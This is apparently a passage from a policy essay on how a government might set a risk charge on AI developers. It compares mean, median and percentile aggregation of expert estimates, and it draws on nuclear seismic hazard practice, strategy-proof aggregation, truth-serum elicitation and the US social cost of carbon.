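### A procedure for expert panels

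The NRC, DOE and EPRI jointly sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to make hazard studies more stable. SSHAC published its guidelines in 1997 as the NRC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis). The goal is for a study to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that informed specialists would reach if they carried it out (quoted in IAEA/ICTP 2005, training slides from a course by the International Atomic Energy Agency and a physics centre in Trieste).

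Experts in a SSHAC study evaluate rival models and data, discuss them at length and explain how much they trust each one. A facilitator then combines their assessments and may exclude outliers or give them less weight. The guidelines define four levels of effort, from a small team at Level 1 to many interacting teams at Level 4. Ake, of the NRC, justifies this effort on the grounds that a study that fails to capture the uncertainty properly may also get the mean wrong.

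The former rivals eventually worked from shared estimates. Between 2008 and 2011, the NRC, DOE and EPRI supported a new model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. PreventionWeb's *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes this work as a Level 3 study.

A central idea in SSHAC's guidelines is to separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. The percentile curves show only the second kind. A US National Academies panel criticised this separation in *Treatment of Uncertainty*, arguing that the dividing line depends on which model an analyst chooses.

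Suppose an analyst treats earthquakes as equally likely anywhere in a region and gets a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for dangerous shaking at a plant. All the uncertainty is due to chance, so the mean and median estimates of that probability are both 1 in 100,000. A second analyst, with the same evidence, assumes that all the danger comes from a fault that has a 10% chance of lying under the plant. If the fault is there, the yearly probability is 1 in 10,000; otherwise it is zero. The mean is still 1 in 100,000, but the median is zero.

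SSHAC had noted that some people preferred the median because it was stable. The National Academies panel replied that no percentile, including the median, is stable under this kind of change in the model.

The criticism applies to some AI estimates more than others. A government that used the median of a simulation like Bates's could change the charge just by describing one step of the model in more detail. A median across experts is safer if each expert has already averaged over their own uncertainty. The panel made a similar point about earthquakes when it suggested showing decision-makers each expert's own mean curve.

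It did not recommend the mean in every case. When new research might raise the estimated hazard during a plant's life, it can be sensible to build more strongly at the start, because a higher estimate could require an expensive retrofit while a lower one would save little. This argument is weaker for an AI charge, because the government can change the charge each year without requiring a retrofit.

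### The 2005 exchange

The dispute over the mean returned when engineers had to plan for extremely rare shaking at Swiss reactors and at a possible nuclear waste store under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The mean tends to fall at a higher percentile when the shaking is rarer. In a Finnish example from Mäntyniemi and colleagues, the mean is closer to the median than to the 84th percentile at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, about halfway between them at 1 in a million, and closer to the 84th percentile at 1 in 10 million.

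Suppose ten equally weighted models are used to estimate the yearly probability of very strong shaking. Nine give 1 in 10 million and one gives 1 in 10,000. The mean is about 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the median, and almost all of it comes from the one model with the high estimate.

Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected to using the mean in such cases, mainly because they considered it unstable and did not think the weights on the models were probabilities. In their view, a weight expresses confidence in a model, so a weighted average is not a true expected value. They accepted that the very strong shaking the mean implied was not enough reason to reject it.

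The point about weights is fair, but it gives no reason to prefer a percentile, which depends on the same weights.

Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied that analysts should remove implausible models or give them little weight, rather than include them and then choose a percentile that ignores them. In the example, cutting the highest model's weight from 10% to 1% lowers the mean to about 1 in 900,000. The mean is still 11 times the median, but anyone can see and challenge the judgement that produced it.

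They also argued that the mean works better in risk calculations because it fits safety goals and cost-benefit analysis, and is easy to combine with the risk from other hazards, such as strong winds. Being easy to combine matters for an AI charge that covers several kinds of disaster. Adding the means for each kind gives the mean for the total, which is generally not true of medians.

Roger Musson objected to using any percentile. He treated a percentile as a single hazard curve from one set of assumptions, which are very unlikely to all be correct. He argued that choosing it would defeat the purpose of a probabilistic analysis, which is to account for all the possibilities. His argument is weaker than McGuire and colleagues' reply, because the median can be a useful summary even if no model that produces it is exactly right, just as a median income can be useful to know even if nobody earns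 exactly that amount.

Mäntyniemi and colleagues favor the mean. They consider a magnitude 7 earthquake in Finland, which analysts might think plausible but extremely rare, and so give a low weight. The mean would still include this possibility, even if experts disagreed about the exact weight, whereas the median would leave it out entirely.

McGuire and colleagues' remedy works only if analysts can recognise an implausible model. Before a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck eastern Japan in 2011, experts did not think one like it was possible there. Giving a doubtful model a low weight is safer than excluding it, because an average cannot include a possibility that analysts have removed. On an AI panel, the same caution would favour giving a poorly reasoned 60% estimate less weight rather than excluding it, unless the expert had plainly misunderstood the question.

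### What other countries chose

An OECD comparison of nine countries, reproduced by Mäntyniemi and colleagues, lists a hazard curve for only five. Belgium, Switzerland and Britain use the mean, and Finland uses the median. Germany uses the 84th percentile at its northern sites and the median at its southern ones.

A country that uses the median can be more cautious than one that uses the mean if it also sets a lower yearly probability. Belgium and Switzerland combine the mean with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, whereas Finland combines the median with 1 in 100,000. At the Loviisa plant, the Finnish rule gives design shaking slightly above 0.1 g. The Belgian and Swiss rule would give less than 0.1 g there, because the mean yearly probability of exceeding 0.1 g is only 1 in 47,000.

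Mäntyniemi and colleagues also calculated what would happen if Finland switched to the mean but kept its 1 in 100,000 threshold.

| Site | Increase in design shaking | Threshold that would avoid an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto | 21% | 1 in 79,000 |
| Hanhikivi | 28% | 1 in 64,000 |
| Loviisa | 47% | 1 in 62,000 |

These increases are for peak acceleration. The full range across sites and vibration frequencies is 16% to 54%. Finnish plants must also cope with more extreme earthquakes, for which the regulator suggests a yearly probability of about 1 in 10 million. Switching to the mean at that probability would raise the shaking by 24% to 104%.

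The last column shows that Finland could adopt the mean without requiring stronger plants, but only by setting a different threshold for each site. A single new threshold would make some sites' requirements stricter and others' looser. Similarly, if a government charged AI developers on the mean and then applied a uniform discount, the total could match a charge based on the median, but developers whose risk was more disputed would pay a larger share.

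### Thirty assessments compared

Aldama-Bustos and Douglas compared thirty hazard assessments from Europe, the Americas, South Africa and Japan, all but one for nuclear facilities. In most of them, the mean shaking at a given yearly probability was between 1 and 1.5 times the median. The 84th percentile was typically about two and a half times the 16th.

Livermore's assessment of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, from a revised study published in 1994, was the clearest outlier. Its 84th percentile was about six times its 16th for peak acceleration and about eleven times for slower shaking. A 2014 assessment of the same plant was not an outlier. When a site had several studies, the later ones usually reported less uncertainty, which Aldama-Bustos and Douglas attribute to better data and experience.

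Fourteen of the thirty assessments followed the SSHAC procedure, and their uncertainty was not clearly larger or smaller than that of the others. The Level 3 studies agreed slightly more closely with one another about how much uncertainty there was. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas suggest that strict regulation and the influence of SSHAC's ideas may have improved the other studies too.

They warn analysts against copying the usual spread just because it is usual, since too wide a spread leads to over-design and too narrow a spread leaves too little safety margin. An AI panel that adopted the SSHAC procedure could expect a better record of why its members disagree, but it should not count on much closer agreement.

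### Where AI differs from earthquakes

Experts disagree much less about earthquakes than about AI risk. At the three Finnish sites, the mean yearly frequency of shaking at 0.1 g was between 1.4 and 1.8 times the median. The highest ratio for any Finnish site and type of shaking was 12.8. For the invented panel of nine AI experts, the ratio was about 19. Switching from the median to the mean would therefore change an AI charge far more than it would change the hazard estimate for a typical reactor.

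Disagreement also affects the design less than it affects the probability. In the thirty assessments, shaking twice as strong was typically about 3 to 11 times rarer. In the middle of that range, a 19-fold difference in probability would change the design shaking by a factor of only about 3.2. An AI charge is proportional to the probability, so it would change by the full factor of 19. Nuclear regulators could therefore tolerate disputes about probability that would be very expensive for an AI developer.

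Analysts also have a record of earthquakes. They use the many small ones to estimate how often large ones happen, and they can check a model against past events, as they did with EPRI's teams. Shaking has exceeded the design level at working plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan in 2007 and North Anna in Virginia in 2011, which let engineers test their assumptions directly. AI incidents have no comparable known relationship to catastrophes, so a government that counted every minor AI accident still could not tell whether the expert who said 0.001% or the one who said 60% was closer to the truth.

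## What would each figure lead developers to do?

Developers need tests and research to find out how dangerous their systems are, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from. They have more reason to do that work if the results are likely to lower the charge than if the results are likely to raise it.

Suppose a government gives 96% of the weight to an expert who puts a developer's risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and 4% to a more worried expert who puts it at 10%. A test would produce a warning sign half the time if the worried expert is right and a quarter of the time if the other is, so the overall chance of a warning is 26%. By Bayes' rule, a warning would raise the worried expert's weight from 4% to 7.7%, and a clean result would lower it to 2.7%. The table gives the charge for a $100 billion loss.

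| Charging figure | Without the test | After a warning | After a clean result | Average with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Mean | $0.50 billion | $0.86 billion | $0.37 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Smooth rule (tL = 20) | $1.21 billion | $2.06 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.19 billion |
| 95th percentile | $0.10 billion | $10 billion | $0.10 billion | $2.67 billion |
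| Highest estimate | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

If the charge is based on the mean estimate, neither this test nor any other changes the average charge, because someone who expects new evidence to raise an estimate on average should raise it already.

A developer charged on the mean still gains from the test if it can act on the result. Suppose it could remove the risk for $600 million. Without the test, removing the risk would cost more than paying the $500 million charge, but after a warning it would save the developer about $260 million. The test has a 26% chance of giving a warning, so it is worth about $68 million to the developer. It is worth the same to society, because the charge equals the expected harm.

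Charging at the 95th percentile discourages the same test. If the test gives a warning, the worried expert's weight rises above 5% and the charge jumps from $100 million to $10 billion. Even if the developer would respond by removing the risk for $600 million, its average cost with the test would be $230 million, compared with the $100 million it would pay without testing.

If the worried expert's weight started at 6% instead of 4%, the developer would be eager to run the test. The charge would start at $10 billion, and a clean result would cut the weight to 4.1% and the charge to $100 million. The test would save the developer $7.3 billion on average. A charge based on the median can jump in the same way, but only when the weight on the high estimates crosses 50%.

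Under the smooth rule, the test lowers the average charge slightly, because part of the charge is a margin for not knowing which expert is right. Under the worst-case rule, which charges on the highest estimate, a test lowers the charge only if it rules that estimate out. A study certain to show which expert was right would cut the average charge from $10 billion to $0.5 billion. The developer would therefore pay up to $9.5 billion for the study, even if nobody would act on the answer. That is far more than the study is worth to a society that cares only about expected harm. A test can also raise the worst-case charge if the experts read its results in opposite ways (see the section on ambiguity aversion).

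All these averages assume that the panel sees every result. A developer that published clean results and hid warnings could reduce its average charge under the mean from $0.50 billion to $0.40 billion, if its silence did not make the experts suspicious. The government could prevent this by requiring developers to register tests before running them.

### A proposal to reward knowledge

Some nuclear engineers want design rules to reward better information directly. In *Explicit Incorporation of Uncertainties in Determination of Safe Shutdown Earthquake*, Hashemi, Elkhoraibi and Gregor (2019) argue that the American code for nuclear buildings can reward ignorance. The code sets a target for the mean yearly probability that an earthquake damages a building, and engineers work back from it to the shaking the building must withstand. In an example with a layer of soil over hard rock, the code required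 the least strength at the most dangerous frequency when engineers knew least about the soil. This happened because uncertainty about the soil's resonant frequency spread the estimated hazard over a wider range of frequencies and lowered its peak.

Hashemi and colleagues also found that the formula behind the code lets engineers design for weaker shaking as they become less sure of a building's strength. Using the mean only partly explains this, because the formula also assumes that the building has at most a 1% chance of failing at the shaking it is designed for. Engineers who are unsure of its strength must make it stronger on average to meet that limit. This lowers the mean probability of failure, which allows them to design for weaker shaking.

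They propose applying the target to the 84th percentile of the failure probability, adjusted so that a well-studied building on a well-studied site would need the same strength as now. At one American plant, this would lower the design shaking by an average of 11% for a building that engineers had modelled in detail and raise it by 9.5% for a pump house they had modelled crudely.

The size of this reward for knowledge depends on an approximation. In the soil example, the proposal allows a mean failure probability of 1.3 in 100,000 when uncertainty is low and 0.73 in 100,000 when it is high. Hashemi and colleagues get these numbers by assuming the mean and the median change in the same proportion. If the probabilities are lognormal, an exact calculation gives about 1.08 and 0.99 in 100,000, so the reward almost disappears.

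With disagreement as wide as that over AI, the reward would turn into a penalty. For lognormal estimates whose logarithms have a standard deviation of s:

84th percentile / mean = exp(s − s²/2)

The ratio of the 84th percentile to the mean rises until s, the measure of how much the experts disagree, reaches 1, and then falls. If the mean is 1%, the 84th percentile is 1.6% when s is 1, 1.0% when s is 2 and 0.2% when s is 3. When two-thirds of the experts are within a factor of ten of the median, s is 2.3. Because the ratio is falling at that point, a developer charged on the 84th percentile would pay less if the experts disagreed more about its systems and the mean stayed the same. A government that wants more research could instead give an explicit discount for it.

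### Exaggeration and the median

Experts who want to influence the charge may also misstate their beliefs. If the most worried expert on the nine-member panel said 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise from 9.7% to 14.1% and the geometric mean of odds from 0.46% to 0.74%, but the median would stay at 0.5%. As shown earlier, the geometric mean is even more sensitive to experts who understate the risk.

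Exaggerating does not help an expert shift the median, because changing an estimate moves the median only if the estimate crosses to the other side of it. Someone who believes 20% and thinks the median of 0.5% is too low gains nothing by saying 90%, since 20% is already above the median. Saying 0.1% would lower the median further. If the mean is used, anyone who thinks the result is too low can raise it by overstating their estimate.

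Moulin (1980) proved a general version of this result in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. It applies when each person has a preferred value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose a rule asks people only for their preferred values, treats everyone equally and never picks a value that everybody likes less than another. If nobody can ever gain by lying, the rule must be a median, possibly with some fixed ballots added to the real ones.

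The government can make the median more cautious by adding fixed ballots, without giving experts a reason to lie. If it added six ballots of 100% and two of 0% to the nine experts' answers, the median would be the seventh-lowest expert's answer, 5%. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) confirms that percentiles, like the median, resist this kind of manipulation and that averages do not.

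*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) models experts who all want society to prosper, but who hold firmly to different beliefs and know what the others believe. When everyone exaggerates, the mean of their reports equals the median of the n true beliefs and n − 1 fixed values spaced evenly at 1/n, 2/n and so on.

For the nine-expert panel, that gives 20%, about twice the mean of their honest estimates. The expert who believes 60% reports 100%, the one who believes 20% reports 80%, and the other seven all report zero. The sceptics cannot offset the high reports because they cannot go below zero, while the worried experts can report far more than they believe. Real experts often do not know one another's views, and Dietrich and List point out that some may care about telling the truth as well as the outcome. The mean would then be less distorted,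 but it would still tend to be too high when most honest estimates are low.

The theorems behind the median's protection apply to experts who want the figure to be close to their own belief, but a developer's employee may simply want a low charge. Suppose the expert who believes the risk is 2% is such an employee and reports 0.001%. The median drops from 0.5% to 0.1%, which cuts the charge by 80%, while the mean drops only from 9.7% to 9.5%. The mean therefore gives a government more protection than the median against developers on the panel, but less against alarmists.

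Asking experts several connected questions creates further openings. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that someone attempts a major attack and the chance that an attempt succeeds:

| | Attempt | Success | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Expert B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Expert C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The median total is 5%, but multiplying the other two medians gives 4%. If the government uses the product, expert B can raise the result to 5% by reporting a 25% chance of success instead of 10%. Dietrich and List prove that in such cases no rule can both give consistent results and prevent manipulation while also accepting any consistent set of answers and treating experts and their answers even-handedly. The government can avoid the problem by asking each expert only for the total risk.

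### Can a government pay experts to be honest?

Forecasting tournaments reward people whose predictions prove accurate, but that does not work for a catastrophe. Lehmann (2024) illustrates why in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, using the example of a company that wants to know its risk of bankruptcy. An adviser who will be paid only if the company survives has an incentive to say the risk is zero.

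The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Trout would use to set developers' fees, avoids the need to wait for an outcome. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, introduced it. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts how many others will choose each answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

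score for an answer = ln(share who chose it / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

Respondents can expect a higher score for answering honestly because people tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which respondents choose between a high and a low answer. Those whose evidence points to "high" expect 76% of the others to say "high", while those whose evidence points to "low" expect only 34% to do so. A respondent in the first group therefore expects "high" to be more common than the whole group predicts on average. If everyone else is honest and the group is large, this respondent expects to score 0.19 for saying "high" and −0.24 for saying "low".

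The method needs multiple-choice answers, so experts on a panel would have to pick a range, such as 0.1% to 1%, instead of giving an exact probability. It also needs enough respondents. When Witkowski and Parkes reduced their example to three people, the respondent expected to do better by lying.

Tests of the method have given mixed results. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. Without the truth serum, 43% were tails, and with it, 47% were. In a similar experiment with dice, the truth serum also made people more honest, but they still reported too many high rolls.

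Lehmann argues that most such studies do not test the scoring method. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would reward honesty, without explaining how, so the improvement may have come from that message. Showing people their scores made little further difference in the dice experiment. A government could not easily rely on the message alone, because developers with billions of dollars at stake would study the formula.

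Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups are inferior to others. Agreement should have risen if the truth serum made people more candid, but the average score was about 23 out of 50 with the serum and 25 without it. The result does not prove that people lied more, since some may have thought harder and sincerely rejected the statements, but it leaves the evidence for using the method on a panel weak.

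Another difficulty is that the theory assumes respondents do not care how their answers are used. If the fee is based on the mean, a developer's representative on a nine-member panel can save the company about $220 million on a $100 billion loss by reporting a risk of zero instead of 2%. The reward for honesty would have to be larger than that. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's answer when computing that developer's fee. This is cheaper, but it gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the risk, because its answer then affects only its rivals' fees.

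Developers could also agree on what to report. Lehmann describes an experiment with peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how their reports compare with others' reports. Players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, and people paid a fixed amount were more honest. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that this comparison favoured fixed pay, because telling the truth took little effort and the researchers had not pointed out that honesty could be a good strategy.

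A yearly survey of a few large developers would give them similar chances to learn to coordinate. Trout would fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. The scheme's large majority of independent experts seems a more reliable defence because it works even if nobody detects the collusion.

### Invest in safety, carry on or leave?

A higher charge does not always lead to more safety work. Suppose a developer expects to earn $8 billion from a system before paying the charge. A safety measure would cost $2 billion and lead all nine experts to halve their estimates. For a $100 billion loss, its profit would be:

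| Charging figure | Without the measure | With the measure | Best choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $7.5 billion | $5.75 billion | Operate without the measure |
| Mean | −$1.7 billion | $1.1 billion | Operate with the measure |
| Highest estimate | −$52 billion | −$24 billion | Withdraw the system |

Under the median, the safety measure would reduce the charge by only $250 million, so the developer would not adopt it. Under the highest estimate, the charge would exceed the developer's earnings even with the measure in place, so the developer would have no reason to pay for the measure. In this example, the developer would adopt the measure only under the mean.

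The developer invests in the measure only if the government bases the charge on that developer's own risk. If seven developers split an industry-wide charge equally, the developer would keep only a seventh of the $4.9 billion saving under the mean, or $0.7 billion, which is less than the measure costs. A yearly survey also weakens the incentive, though less, because a developer that improves its safeguards the day after the survey waits a year for a lower charge.

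Real safety measures may persuade some experts and not others, and the figure used to set the charge determines which experts a developer gains most by persuading. If a measure led only the three most worried experts to halve their estimates, the charge would fall by $4.7 billion under the mean and not at all under the median. If it persuaded only the six least worried, the charge would fall by about $150 million under the mean and $250 million under the median. Under the highest estimate, persuading the most worried expert alone would cut the charge by $30 billion. A developer might then do whatever that expert recommended, even if other work would make the system safer.

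Withdrawing the system removes the danger only if nobody else offers a similar one. In the example, the expected harm is $9.7 billion without the safety measure and $4.9 billion with it. When the charge drives the developer out, an uncharged company might offer a similar system without the measure. If the chance of that is above 50%, charging by the highest estimate leads to more expected harm than charging by the mean. It would not help much if the second company were abroad, because an AI catastrophe could cross borders.

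The developer might also move abroad itself. If the charge applied only to companies based in the country, and the developer could keep its $8 billion in earnings after moving, it would leave under the mean whenever moving cost less than $6.9 billion. This threshold is the cost of the safety measure plus the remaining charge. Under the median, it would leave only if moving cost less than $0.5 billion.

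Taxes on share trading show how much the tax base matters. Sweden taxed trades made through Swedish brokers from 1984 and doubled the rate in 1986. The economist Steven Umlauf documented that more than half of the trading in Swedish shares had moved to London by 1990. Sweden abolished the tax in 1991. Britain's stamp duty has lasted longer because it applies to shares in British companies wherever the buyer is. Moving a data centre is harder than moving a share trade, so AI developers would probably respond more slowly than Swedish investors did.

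The British approach suggests charging for AI systems sold in the country, wherever a company trained them. A foreign developer would have to pay or give up its customers there. The charge would not reach a developer that sold only elsewhere, or one that released a model for anyone to download and had no local business to tax.

Developers may also avoid a charge by training smaller models. Trout's fee applies only to training runs above a certain size. If the full charge began at that threshold, a developer could save billions by training a model just below it, and a higher charging figure would increase the saving. A fee that started at zero at the threshold and rose gradually with size would remove the sudden jump in the charge.

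Sweden dealt with a similar problem when it introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1992. The charge covered only large boilers, which might have lost business to smaller, uncharged ones. The government therefore returned the revenue to the large plants in proportion to the energy they produced. A plant could still save money by cutting its emissions, but the large plants as a group got back what they paid.

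A refund could also keep an AI developer from moving abroad, if its size did not depend on the developer's own risk. With a refund of $5 billion, the developer charged on the mean would earn $6.1 billion with the safety measure and $3.3 billion without it. It would still adopt the measure, and it would move only if moving cost less than $1.9 billion. Under the highest estimate, the refund would have to exceed $24 billion for the developer to stay.

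## Which figure could a government defend as legitimate?

A charge can give developers the right incentives and still fail if the people it affects reject the way the government set it. Developers would pay billions of dollars for a harm that has never happened, and the public would live with whatever risk remained. Both could reasonably demand four things:

- The government gives reasons that the companies that pay and the people at risk can both examine.
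- It chooses the panel by a fair rule, announced before anyone knows what the members will say.
- The charging figure stays fairly stable unless the evidence changes.
- The figure survives a challenge in court.

### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that no estimate of extinction risk from AI is backed by good enough reasons to guide policy. They start from the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction risk from AI.

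Past cases work well for car insurance, where estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer compares. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

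That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guessing. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. The forecasters' written explanations contained speculation and hardly any quantitative models. Averaging their forecasts would not help if they shared biases. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' numbers. Following this advice would rule out all four charging figures for extinction.

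Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' success on other questions gives a government little evidence that they can estimate very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

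Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore hard but possible to detect. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to an AI catastrophe.

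### Does charging nothing avoid the problem?

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends using probabilities for unusual events. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. The invasion began on 24 February. News coverage in those weeks was conflicting, so the forecasts were useful even without a clear set of past cases. But an invasion by an army already at the border is much easier to judge than a catastrophe decades away.

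A stronger reply is that a government cannot avoid acting on some probability. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, a charge of zero falls less than $10 million short of the expected harm only if the probability is below 0.01%, and that belief is also controversial. A government could have other reasons not to charge, such as preferring safety rules, but it could not claim to be neutral about the risk.

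Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. This is fair to ask of someone who wants to ban it, but less convincing against a charge, which restricts developers less. It also considers only the developers' freedom. The people at risk never agreed to bear the danger, and they could equally object to the state exposing them to it based on a disputed belief that it is small.

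A reader of the essay also noted that to judge a policy, a government needs to know how large the risk would be without it. But AI companies already make their systems controllable because customers want that, and nobody can say what AI development without any safety work would look like. This makes it very hard to estimate how much good a safety law would do. A charge avoids part of this problem because the panel can estimate the risk from a developer's systems with their existing safeguards.

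Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument to any AI disaster that threatens billions of lives. It has less force against something like an AI-assisted attack on a power grid:

- Past cyberattacks give some evidence about how often people try and how often they succeed.
- Experiments can measure how much a model helps an attacker.
- Forecasters can answer questions about the next year or two and receive a score.

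Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects, and they ask for less justification when the stakes are lower. Evidence is still lacking for the largest attacks, which small ones may not help to predict. But a government could justify a charge on this risk much better than one on extinction.

### How the United States priced carbon

The closest precedent for an official number drawn from disputed models is the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the damage from emitting one more metric ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used it to compare the costs and benefits of regulations, but did not collect it as a tax.

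In 2008 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals sent a fuel economy rule back to the Department of Transportation because the department had put no value on lower emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied, but said the value was "certainly not zero". The same reasoning would count against a government that cited disagreement among experts as its only reason to charge AI developers nothing.

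The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases, a group of federal agencies, then averaged the results of three models of the climate and the economy. Its *Technical Support Document* (2021) gives the average at three discount rates, which set how much less a dollar of damage counts for each year it lies in the future. The averages for 2020 are $14 at a 5% rate, $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%. The document also gives the 95th percentile at the 3% rate, $152, to represent unusually bad outcomes.

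| Period | Main value per ton | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 and from 2021 | $51 | Damage worldwide, 3% discount rate |
| 2017–2020 | $1 to $7 | Damage in the US only, rates of 3% to 7% |
| EPA from late 2023 | $190 | Damage worldwide, 2% rate, new models |
| From May 2025 | None | Agencies told not to put a value on the damage |

The figures for 2017 to 2020 come from *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024). The $190 comes from EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which also gives $120 at a 2.5% discount rate and $340 at 1.5%. EPA again averaged three damage estimates with equal weights. It no longer published a 95th percentile, because it had built society's dislike of risk into the calculation. That is arguably better economics, but it made the caution harder to see, because the $190 combines caution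 with expected damage, and readers can no longer compare two figures as they could with $51 and $152.

The second Trump administration abandoned the value. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, a May 2025 memorandum, Clark (2025) told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions, even when they had to count them, because the uncertainties were "too great". If an appeals court required a value, agencies were to ask the Department of Justice whether they could decline to follow the ruling in other cases. Clark makes much the same argument about carbon as Narayanan and Kapoor make about AI, and in practice the guidance values the damage at zero.

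In February 2026, EPA revoked its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public and repealed its emissions standards for vehicles. It estimated that the repeal would benefit Americans by up to $1 trillion. According to Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, EPA left climate damage out of that estimate, calling it too uncertain. Using its own model, the research group estimates that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks alone would have a net cost of $700 billion or more by 2050. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from the group counting more of the fuel that drivers would have saved.

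*GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that states including Massachusetts and California have challenged the revocation, and that the case was still pending on 19 November 2026. E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* reported that EPA defended the repeal as a matter of legal interpretation rather than science, so the ruling may not settle whether agencies can ignore the social cost of carbon.

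### What averaging protected

Averaging protected the carbon value from disputes over which model was right. In 2023, EPA tried another way of weighting its three damage estimates, and the result for 2020 changed by less than 1%. Averaging worked because the three estimates were similar, and estimates from a panel on AI risk would not be.

Averaging the models did not protect the estimate from changes to other assumptions. The first Trump administration still averaged the same models, but its estimate of the social cost of carbon fell from about $51 to between $1 and $7 because officials counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates. The discount rate also explains much of EPA's later increase. Lowering it from 3% to 2% would alone have raised the old $51 to $121.

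Opponents used this sensitivity to attack the whole exercise. Michaels, Dayaratna and Lewis (2022), in comments published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, said that officials could easily manipulate the value for political purposes. They said that with different assumptions about warming and plant growth, one leading model gives very low values and a substantial chance that emissions do more good than harm. EPRI (2021), the electricity industry's research institute, complained that agencies had released new values in final rules without inviting comment, and that this had contributed to the value's political instability. EPA obtained an outside peer review and public comments for its 2023 revision, but the next administration still dropped the value.

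A charge on AI developers would have similar weak points. A new administration could cut the charge for human extinction by about 96% by counting only American lives, without changing the panel or its mean. It could also lower the cap on the harm or shorten the period the charge covers. A legislature that wants a stable charge therefore has to set these choices in law along with the charging figure.

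### Asking experts what they would accept

Economists disagree about the discount rate, much as AI experts disagree about catastrophe risk. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) looked for common ground by asking each expert to recommend a single rate for public projects that affect future generations, then to give the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending.

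Drupp and colleagues chose their experts by a public rule. They searched 103 leading journals for work on the subject and found 627 experts, 185 of whom gave numerical answers. The recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. But more than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

The three-quarters figure is more useful than the 92% figure. The 92% includes both an expert who would accept only 1% and another who would accept only 3%, even though no rate is acceptable to both. Even when experts do agree on a range, the choice of rate within it can matter a lot, since moving from 3% to 2% more than doubled the value of carbon.

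A government could ask AI experts for their best estimate of the risk, then for the lowest and highest figures they would accept as the basis for a charge. The second question should ask about the charge rather than the risk itself because a probability, unlike a discount rate, is not partly a value judgement. An expert who believes the risk is 0.1% should not pretend that it might be 2%, but might still accept 2% as the basis for a charge because so many colleagues disagree.

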